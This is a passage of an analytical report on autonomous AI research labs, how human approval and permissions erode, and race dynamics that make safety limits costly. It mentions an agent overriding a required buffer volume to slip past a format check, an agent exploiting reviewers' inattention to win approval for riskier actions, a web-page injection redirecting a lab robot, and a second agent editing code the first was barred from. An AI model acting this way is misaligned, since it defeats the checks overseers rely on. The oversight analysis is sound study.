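On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two research systems that left the laboratory work to people. One of them, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin resembles Drexler's services in that it coordinates separate programs, two that search the literature and one that analyses data.

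Robin first reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms. It chose to look for drugs that help certain retinal cells swallow debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in a tournament judged by a language model. The researchers tested the top five candidates, and one compound, Y-27632, worked. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound affected. The activity of one gene, ABCA1, had tripled, which made it a possible new drug target. The researchers also tested ten drugs from a second list. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

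People chose the disease, ran every experiment and replaced the material that Robin had proposed for the cells to swallow with beads that were easier to get. Specialists also had to write careful instructions for the data analysis. Robin chose the mechanism, the drugs and the follow-up, so it did much of the thinking even though it could not carry out the work. It succeeded with Y-27632 partly because its search found a paper that had already shown that the compound helps such cells.

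The claims about Robin became narrower between preprint and publication. The 2025 preprint credited Robin with automating "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and finding a novel treatment. The later abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), claims full automation only for hypothesis generation and data analysis, and refers to promising candidates. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published version also includes validation in primary human cells. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the developers said that the finding was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a move by AlphaGo that no expert had expected.

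Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that generate hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in tournaments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues built it to work with a scientist, and experts took part in all three of its laboratory tests (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2026).

In one test, the system looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues report that experts chose five candidates from its top 30, and three of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. The system then searched, without expert feedback, for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts picked the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. In one line of leukaemia cells, KIRA6 halved growth at an eighteenth of the concentration needed in non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia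 lines needed five to ten times more of the drug than the control cells did, so a dose strong enough for those cancers would probably harm healthy cells first.

In another test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. In two days, and without robots, it proposed as its top hypothesis that the pieces attach to the tails of various viruses, which matched what a human team had found in experiments but not yet published.

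Neither *Nature* paper compares its system with experts who spent the same time on the problem without it. In a weaker comparison, experts ranked Co-Scientist's proposals for 11 research problems against those of three other AI models, with 1 the best rank and 4 the worst. Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5.

A test in which Co-Scientist started from experts' best guesses is more relevant to comparing agents with people using tools. The ratings of these guesses at first rose about as fast as those of the system's own ideas, and later overtook them. The experts' guesses seem to have added something the system lacked, although the ratings came from the system's own tournaments, not from experiments.

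### Software that judges its own results

A research cycle without people needs software that can tell success from failure. Robin's analysis found that cells treated with ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells, while a human analysis of the same experiment found 1.75 times as much. Both analyses found an improvement, so the error, whoever made it, would probably not have changed the next step. But it would matter a great deal to a firm deciding whether to spend $200 million on trials.

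The same weakness affected the main claim of Berkeley's A-Lab, that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software identified the products by comparing each powder's X-ray scattering pattern with the one expected for the target. In 2024, a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predicted materials had different metals in an orderly arrangement, while in the known ones the metals were mixed at random over the same positions. The two can scatter X-rays similarly, and the automated analysis did not consider the disordered version. The correction mentioned in the last section followed in January 2026.

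The A-Lab's robots had worked as intended, mixing and heating powders for more than two weeks without a break, which was an achievement. The chemists criticized how the project predicted which materials would be new and how it interpreted the results. Both tasks require judgement that an experienced crystallographer uses almost without thinking. If the chemists were right, running the A-Lab for another month would have produced more of the same mistakes.

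### Six days alone with a research question

The most detailed test so far of agents working alone on an open question comes from AI research, where the experiments are programs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data has changed too much for a model's predictions to be trusted. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

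The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow, though each found some minor results interesting.

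The two agents started with hypotheses much like the human authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither fundamentally changed course after the first ten hours, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. These are failures of exploration, one of the two conditions Gwern attached to the proof.

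The agents received plenty of criticism. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, including that the examples were hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and treated serious flaws as no more important than small ones. Kirgis and colleagues think developers could use such reviews to train better researchers, but caution that a reviewer that has seen only bad papers may simply reject everything.

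The study is limited because it covers only two questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the software around the model is a less likely explanation. The study had no group of researchers working with the same agents for six days, so it can't show how much better a researcher and an agent would have done together.

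### Whether better models will remove the weakness

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that failures like these come from how developers build the models, and that larger models won't fix them. They accept that current systems are useful partners for scientists. They limit their argument to natural science, where a synthesis may take months and the result still needs interpretation. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error within seconds.

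Part of their case is that journals mostly publish successes, so a model trained on papers learns little about failed experiments or the tricks that make a procedure work. They cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failures beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making certain crystals. This supports Gwern more than they acknowledge, because an automated laboratory can record every failed run, and autonomy could therefore supply some of the knowledge that the literature lacks. People could also keep such records, but that would take more discipline.

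They also think that training narrows the range of ideas. After a model has learned from text, developers usually adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer familiar ones. To test this, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to suggest new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, repeated answers from one model scored 0.72 for materials and 0.76 for biology. Answers from different companies' models scored 0.64 and 0.69. Asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas for materials from 2.9 to only 3.6. The experiment did not compare the models with scientists, who might also think alike after reading the same paper. Still, a firm that runs many agents to find unusual ideas may get fewer than it expects.

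Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The reasoning ability of the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success there, and the software around it for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues infer from this that better software won't fix these failures. The result also gives some reason to expect that better models will reduce them.

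Models have improved quickly. According to Nature Asia, Robin used o4-mini and Claude 3.7, which were already several generations old when *Nature* published the paper. Before Kirgis and colleagues revealed their results, they surveyed a dozen collaborators who work on AI. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one. The collaborators were much better at predicting the failures of judgement, and 10 of 12 expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. This suggests that the agents' engineering ability has exceeded expectations but their research judgement has not, at least on two questions in mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the results will be better evidence than either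 side has now.

Bisht and colleagues are therefore persuasive about the systems they tested but less so about the cause. Even if the weakness is inherent in the training, as they say, developers could change it. They suggest using simulators to check a model's reasoning and giving the model a lasting record of its beliefs that it updates after each experiment, neither of which requires a person in the loop.

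### Better research or more of it

Autonomy seems to improve results when the goal is a number that software can measure quickly and reliably. Kirgis and colleagues list several AI research tasks where agents have beaten human experts, such as making a small language model train faster, and all of them had a fixed score. The protein-design laboratory in the last section had a similar advantage, because heat tolerance is easy to measure. In such work a system can make many attempts, discard the bad ones and end up with something better than a person would have found. A confined system can also offer much of this gain, as the last section explained.

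When success is hard to measure, more attempts mostly produce more material for people to check. This happens with tools as well as agents. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a tool that predicts crystals, proposed 2.2 million structures, and other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time of publication. Bisht and colleagues recount that two materials scientists examined the proposals and found that the overwhelming majority were not new, not practical to make or not useful. They also cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it.

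Published papers can also make autonomous systems look better than they are. An agent can write papers so cheaply that its developer can submit many and announce only the ones that reviewers accept. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one was accepted. Its developers disclosed all three, but other developers don't have to. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven AI-scientist systems and marks only three as generating hypotheses, running experiments and writing papers. All three work in computer science, where an experiment needs no chemicals and a conference paper can count as the final product.

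The most direct comparison of agents with people using AI is a controlled study that Bisht and colleagues cite. People working closely with AI produced the best scientific results, and quality fell under full automation. Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong mainly at a few decisions, such as which hypothesis to drop and when to stop exploring. A scientist could make those decisions without approving hundreds of experiments. An hour with a scientist before the agent stopped exploring would have lengthened the six-day project by less than 1%.

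## How limits on a research system are relaxed in practice

A laboratory is more likely to hand over its research cycle through a series of small changes to a confined system than in one decision. Someone might point out that the system would choose better experiments if it could see the raw data, or that the robots stand idle every Saturday because nobody is in to approve the next run. Each request is reasonable, and whoever decides on it compares the laboratory after the change with the laboratory as it is now, which already includes every earlier concession.

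The table lists seven permissions of this kind. Together they can remove all four limits on a system's actions, next steps, questions and resources.

| Permission | What the laboratory gains | What check it loses | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Better choices of experiment | Staff no longer select what the system learns from | Easy to stop, but hard to undo if a developer has trained a model on the data |
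| More materials | More possible solutions | A short list of ingredients that limited what a mistake could produce | Easy, unless the best results depend on the new materials |
| Code and internet access | Current literature and the system's own analysis | Staff no longer see everything that goes in and out | Easy to switch off, but nobody can recall information that has left |
| Direct control of instruments | Nobody has to turn designs into machine instructions | A person who might notice an odd instruction | Harder once staff lose practice, and physical effects may be permanent |
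| Fewer approvals | Shorter waits and less staff time | A chance to stop a bad experiment before it starts | Easy on paper, but hard once there are more experiments than staff can review |
| Longer runs | Work at night and on larger projects | Regular moments when someone asks whether the work is going the right way | Easy for the next run, but the time and materials already spent are gone |
| Choice of the question | Projects that people overlooked | Human judgement about what is worthwhile or too dangerous | Hardest, because budgets, staff and equipment come to depend on the system's programme |

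Laboratories do not have to grant these permissions in order. DeepLearning.AI's *Put the Lab in the Loop* calls Robin nearly autonomous, although the system never had control of instruments.

Some permissions are more dangerous together than separately. Web access alone can let a system leak data, and instrument control alone can let it ruin an experiment. If a system has both, a malicious instruction on a web page could change what a robot mixes. A committee that approves web access one year and instrument control the next may never examine the combination.

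Permissions also become harder to withdraw as they accumulate. If each of the seven raises a laboratory's output by 15%, withdrawing one would reduce output by 13%. Together they multiply output by 2.66, so returning to the original limits would reduce it by 62%. Because the permissions were granted one at a time, nobody had to approve a change that large, but reversing them all means proposing one.

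### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The best-documented case of successive permissions given to a research system is an experiment that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks published in February 2026. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 worked on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. Each reaction combines a DNA template with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), salts, amino acids and sources of energy. GPT-5 had to find mixtures that would make a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram. It designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Robots filled the plates, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each mixture glowed.

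At Step 0, GPT-5 had a list of ingredients but no examples or earlier results. It designed 7,502 mixtures from what it had learned in training. It also wrote in its notebook entries that copies of the same mixture could vary by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff responded by changing several stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

At Step 1, GPT-5 received the results of Step 0 and designed cheaper mixtures with similar yields. In its notebooks, it suggested so many ingredients that weren't on the list that the staff asked it to rank them. They bought those on sale and made them available at Step 2 or Step 3. GPT-5 used the new ingredients sparingly at Step 2, but costs fell again and yields rose.

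Step 3 brought by far the largest extension of access. The researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and a recent paper describing the best existing recipe. It could also see raw fluorescence readings, pipetting errors, reagent lot numbers and the actual time each plate had spent in the incubator. Now that GPT-5 had a computer, it was convenient to give it the code of the program that checked its designs too, so the researchers did. This made it easier to send back more data. Performance jumped, and many mixtures beat the earlier record for plates of this size.

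Steps 4 and 5 brought further gains. The six steps took six months, but the last three took only two months. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the existing record of $698, which another research group had set. The yield was also 27% higher.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5 set the record three rounds after it got access to a computer, a browser and the relevant papers. But between Steps 2 and 3, Ginkgo's staff had also switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the lysate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that these changes make the gains difficult to attribute. The researchers could have separated the causes by giving the better lysate to a second copy of GPT-5 without that access, but they report no such comparison.

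The costs give another reason for doubt. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of reaction divided by the grams of protein in it:

- earlier record: $1,676 / 2.4 = $698
- best new mixture: about $1,283 / 3.04 = $422

The cost per litre therefore fell by about $393. In the earlier recipe, everything except the lysate and DNA cost only about $144 a litre, so most of the saving must have come from using less of those two. The methods section gives standard amounts of both for all reactions, lower than in the earlier recipe, and all six of the best mixtures contain exactly those amounts, so much of the saving per litre may come from the laboratory's protocol rather than GPT-5's designs. The record yields also come from small tubes that people filled by hand, where the reaction gets more oxygen. In the robots' plates, the cheapest mixture made 0.29 grams per litre, compared with about 0.25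 for the earlier recipe, although another of GPT-5's mixtures reached 0.72.

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in their results, though their figures for the six steps add up to 28,008. OpenAI gives a count of more than 36,000 on 580 plates, which also appears in the paper's discussion.

Several limits stayed in place throughout. A program checked the format of every design, including the plate layout, controls, number of copies and ingredient volumes. GPT-5 had to produce twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed this check. Two bad plates passed the check. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the staff tightened the check to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well.

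GPT-5 also never controlled the instruments directly. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions. Smith and colleagues say they chose this so that GPT-5 would explore biology instead of debugging robot code. People also prepared and loaded the materials.

The researchers dropped one check after Step 2. Until then, a second language model, prompted to act as a senior scientist, had criticised and scored the designs. Costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4 without it. The check had probably added little, since both high-scoring and low-scoring designs had produced good mixtures. For Step 5, the researchers introduced a new scoring method based on criteria that human experts had written.

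### How approval weakens while the rule stays the same

A laboratory can also lose a check without changing any rule. People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right tend to watch it less closely, a tendency that researchers who study pilots and other operators call automation complacency. Suppose one experimental plan in 500 is dangerous and a careful review takes five minutes. A reviewer then has to read for about 42 hours, on average, to find one dangerous plan. A colleague who approves everything unread will make the same decision on the other 499, so their manager can learn almost nothing from the approval record about which of them is paying attention.

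Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents whose users only give approval. They add that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit this inattention to gradually get approval for riskier actions.

The most detailed measurements come from programming. At the time of Anthropic's first study of its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asked users by default to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

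Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that account but don't measure how many errors people missed. Only about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

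Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause. Growing trust and more ambitious tasks may have contributed. In a separate sample of actions by customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

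Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested directly whether people notice danger. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved an agent's actions, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

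Fatigue explains only part of this apparent complacency, since even people early in a session missed about five in six dangerous commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where a mistake could not harm their own projects, and they might have been more careful at work. Real users approved 97% of requests for individual actions, but this proves little because most requests are probably safe. They rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that people examine a plan much more closely than the repeated small steps in carrying it out. A laboratory that wants real human control may therefore do better to ask people for a few decisions about plans than to ask them constantly to approve individual actions.

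Anthropic then changed the rule to match the habit, and from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several of its plans used a program to check each action instead of asking the user. In the company's test, this program blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and benefits when customers let its agents work for longer, but people blocked so few of the commands that a moderately good program could do better.

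These results may not carry over to laboratories. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that trust may grow more slowly where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The difficulty of checking could also make reviewers give up sooner. Interrupting an agent is also a weaker safeguard in a laboratory, because a chemist can't unmix two reagents the way a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file.

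### An agent injects a mouse

In an experiment that Wired reported in late October 2026, an agent run by Exin Therapeutics, a start-up working on brain diseases, chose a gene therapy for a living mouse with epilepsy and injected it into the animal's brain. Nobody could undo the injection. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* quotes the company's co-founder, Gabriel Ocana-Santero, as saying that existing surgical robots have better mechanics than his equipment, but that a human always decided which operation those robots would perform.

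According to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*, the agent received a spreadsheet of 19 possible gene therapies and control of a motorised surgical rig with a camera. It picked a therapy meant to strengthen a signal that calms brain activity. It chose a target region, rejecting another partly because an earlier study there had failed, and calculated the coordinates from three papers. MeteoWeb's *Un agente IA ha scelto una terapia e l'ha iniettata nel cervello* (2026) adds that the agent set the injection's volume (250 nanolitres), speed and waiting times.

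People kept control of several important steps. A veterinary surgeon opened the skull, which the agent was not allowed to do. A vet also approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to all the motors. The agent could not change the equipment's code or override its fixed maximum volume.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, the company's third choice. Infobae's *Un agente de IA eligió una terapia y la inyectó* (2026) reports that the more powerful Claude Opus 5.5 refused to guide the needle. Opus 5 completed a rehearsal with water and graph paper but would not operate on the animal, on the grounds that it might have to stop halfway. Exin's own rules did not change. The two models' refusals were an additional check, which the company removed by switching to a model that would do the work.

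A second limit may have weakened during the operation. After a disconnection, the needle's calculated position was 34 millimetres along an axis where the rig could reach only 30, so the agent stopped. The team reset the reference point and asked it to try again, but the result was the same and it stopped again. The agent was right to stop, because someone had moved the rig by hand during a pause and the software had lost track of its position.

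Accounts differ on who then corrected the code. Infobae reports that, according to The Decoder, a researcher did it by hand, while according to Wired, it was another agent, running on Opus 5, that nobody had told an operation was under way. If Wired is right, the ban on changing code applied to the agent at the needle but not to the team's other agent, which knew less about the danger. Banning one agent from a task gives little protection if people can give the task to another.

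The operation took a little over an hour instead of the usual 45 minutes or so. Felesteen, an Arabic-language news site, attributes the extra time to waiting for human approvals, though the positioning fault probably contributed. Ocana-Santero says the mouse is recovering well, but there are no data yet on whether it has fewer seizures. The evidence for the whole episode is his own account, and the Israeli news site Ynet notes that the results have not appeared in a peer-reviewed study.

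### Erosion or earned trust

A more favourable reading is that Ginkgo and OpenAI did roughly what they should have done. They began with a narrow task, widened access after several rounds, tightened a check when it failed and dropped another that seemed useless. The stakes were also low, since the worst plate produced no protein. People properly earn trust through staged access too. A hospital, for example, lets a trainee surgeon close wounds before operating alone. Karnofsky expected people to relax human review in this way.

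A system's record can justify trust only if it is long enough to reveal the danger in question. If accidents happen independently with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true rate is one accident in 1,000 runs, a laboratory that completes 480 runs, the number of plates Smith and colleagues count, has a 62% chance of seeing no accident. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 consecutive runs without an accident. A few months of smooth operation can therefore justify permissions whose failures would do little harm, but not ones that could cause a rare disaster.

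The record also has to come from similar work. GPT-5's plates at Step 2 could show that it designed sensible mixtures, but not how it would behave with a web browser. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run with a specified set of tools in a specified environment. Changing the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate, requiring the developer to reapply, with a faster review for minor changes. Under this scheme, the new access at Step 3 would have required a fresh assessment. Smith and colleagues explain that access in terms of better performance, and set out no safety record that GPT-5 had to reach first.

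A laboratory can test its reviewers as well as its agent. It can occasionally slip a dangerous plan into the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and measure how often reviewers catch it. The laboratory has grounds to rely on approval if they catch it most of the time, but the approval step is mostly a formality if they catch it one time in seven.

If people grant permissions based on evidence, they should sometimes refuse a request or withdraw a permission after a failure. Ginkgo's tighter format check is a small example. If every change over several years gives the system more freedom, including the changes after accidents, erosion is the more likely explanation. Checking whether anyone wrote down in advance what result would justify the next permission is even more informative, because people who already want to go ahead will find almost any record good enough.

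Felesteen reports that Exin, which for safety reasons does not currently let its agents open the skull, is considering giving them wider surgical permissions. A long series of injections with few injuries, followed by rehearsals of the skull opening, would be a good reason to lift that ban, but saving 15 minutes of a vet's time would not.

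## When rivalry between firms makes limits costly to keep

A laboratory without rivals can keep limits on its AI and just finish later, but one with a rival may also lose the patent. A game-theoretic model of two firms shows when this risk is large enough to make firms abandon their limits.

Suppose two equally good firms, A and B, are looking for the same drug, and the patent is worth 100. Each firm can confine its research system or make it autonomous. If both make the same choice, each wins the patent half the time. If only one firm uses an autonomous system, it wins 70% of the time. Autonomy also costs its user an expected c in accidents and legal claims. The table shows each firm's expected payoff, with firm A's first.

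| | Firm B confined | Firm B autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A confined** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 − c |
| **Firm A autonomous** | 70 − c, 30 | 50 − c, 50 − c |

If B is confined, switching to autonomy takes A from 50 to 70 − c. If B is autonomous, switching takes A from 30 to 50 − c. A gains 20 − c either way, and the same is true for B, so both firms switch whenever c is below 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm ends up with 50 − c but would have had 50 if both had stayed confined.

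The result depends heavily on the 70% figure. If later bottlenecks such as clinical trials cut the lone firm's chance to 55%, it gains only 5 − c by switching. A firm that expects to lose 10 through accidents would give up confinement at 70% but keep it at 55%.

The firms also ignore external harm. Suppose c is 10 and each autonomous laboratory does an expected 30 of damage to outsiders. Both firms still switch and receive 40 each, while outsiders lose 60. If liability rules made the firms pay for this damage, c would rise to 40 and both would stay confined.

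Autonomy may also have benefits that the game leaves out. Patients may get the drug sooner, and an earlier drug may earn more. If the prize grew to 120 when both firms used autonomous agents, each would receive 60 − c, and both would be better off than under mutual restraint if c were below 10.

### Patent races

Economists have long studied contests of this kind. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race between identical firms in which the first to make a discovery takes the whole prize. Each firm i spends an amount xᵢ at the start, which gives it a constant rate of success h(xᵢ). Its chance of eventually winning is its share of the total rate:

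chance of winning = h(xᵢ) / (h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ))

If autonomy makes one of two firms k times faster, that firm wins with probability k / (k + 1). Removing the scientist from the 48-hour research cycle described earlier made it 2.4 times faster, so the faster firm would win 71% of races to a patent. The same change made the whole 12-year drug programme only 1.17 times faster, so the firm would win 54% of races to market. The 70% and 55% used in the game are therefore reasonable guesses for the patent and market races.

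A constant rate of success makes luck important, since even a slow firm might make the discovery on the first day. If research always took a fixed time, the faster firm would win every race, and autonomy would be worth up to 50 in the game however small its lead. Drug research involves a lot of luck because many promising molecules fail, but a small lead may still matter more than it does in Loury's formula.

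Loury found that when more firms join the race, each spends less, but the first discovery comes sooner on average. The firms duplicate each other's work, and each spends more than is best for the group because it ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances. Too many firms also enter the race. Giving AI tools more autonomy works like extra spending, since part of what one firm gains is taken from its rivals.

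Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the level that is best for society. Under some conditions a monopolist also gains by pre-empting potential competitors, so a company might automate its laboratory before any rival has appeared. The paper adds that markets may produce research that is too fast but includes too few gambles on uncertain projects. Firms racing each other may therefore run many quick experiments on familiar ideas.

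### Racing to the Precipice

In patent-race models, firms move faster by spending more money. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. They designed the model for a race to build the first powerful AI, but they say it also fits other technology races where being first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

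Consider n teams that know nobody's skill, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

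Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas with µ = 2, which means that skill can add up to two points to a team's score and dropping all precautions adds one.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
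| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Reducing enmity or making skill more important relative to risk-taking always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

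The surprising result is that knowing about rivals' progress adds to the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Publishing the progress of autonomous laboratories could lead their competitors to do the same.

In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laboratory can have an accident and still lose a patent race. Skill is also easier to judge in an established industry than in a race to build something new. A start-up with a single drug may have an enmity close to e = 1, because losing the race and causing a disaster could both bankrupt it, while a large company with fifty other products can survive losing one race.

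### What makes restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies don't already race to the bottom on safety, given how much they value reaching the market early. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. These forces mostly protect the people who take the drug. A drug that passes its trials is equally safe whether a person or a program picked the molecule, so these forces do much less to keep limits on the AI used in early research.

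Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely between firms that would all benefit from restraint:

- each firm trusts the others to hold back
- mutual restraint is worth a lot
- a firm that holds back alone loses little
- a firm that breaks ranks gains little
- everyone does badly if nobody holds back

In the two-firm game, a firm gains 20 − c from autonomy whatever its rival does, so even being certain that the rival will hold back gives it no reason to do the same. Trust matters if mutual restraint brings an extra benefit, such as lighter inspections for an industry with no accidents. Suppose that c is 10 and that this benefit is worth 15 to each firm. A firm that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can then expect 30 + 35p from confinement and 40 + 20p from autonomy, so it should stay confined if p is above two thirds.

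Repeated contests also make limits easier to keep. Suppose again that c is 10, with no extra benefit, and that both firms stay confined until one switches to an autonomous system, after which both use autonomous systems permanently. The firm that switches first gains 10 now and loses 10 in every later contest. Switching is worthwhile only if the firm gives each contest less than half the weight of the one before. If the switch goes unnoticed for two contests, it is worthwhile at any weight below 71%. Drug contests last for years, so a manager who expects to leave in five may care little about the next one.

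Firms therefore need to see whether their rivals are keeping their word. This does not conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, which concerns what firms know about each other's skill. Two companies could let an inspector confirm that people approve their experiments without revealing how close either is to developing a drug. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

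An industry can also organise the inspections itself. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. Firms that agree on safety can still compete over everything else.

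### First in class or best in class

Drug markets are seldom winner-take-all, unlike the game and Loury's model. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* covers 492 drugs launched between 1986 and 2012 in 131 classes, or groups of competing drugs that work in a similar way. Ten years after the first launch in a class, the first drug's market share was on average six percentage points higher than later entrants' shares. It led the market in fewer than half of the classes. A lead of three years or more brought a fairly sizeable advantage, while the consultancy calls a lead of a year or less "meaningless". The 1.75 years saved in the 12-year example fall between the two.

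These figures probably understate the value of coming first, because McKinsey included only drugs that had at least one competitor while under patent. This excludes drugs whose patents kept out every rival, for which coming first is most valuable. The first entrant's advantage also grew, from five percentage points for launches before 2000 to ten for later ones.

A drug that closely follows the first to market may lose less than one that arrives much later. *When Is It Too Late?*, a 2025 study by another consultancy, L.E.K. Consulting, examined 189 later entrants that American regulators had approved between 2012 and 2023. The 28 that followed the first drug within two years had average American sales of about $1.12 billion in their fifth year, some of it forecast, compared with about $380 million for the other 161. Part of the gap may arise because companies hurry into the most promising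 classes.

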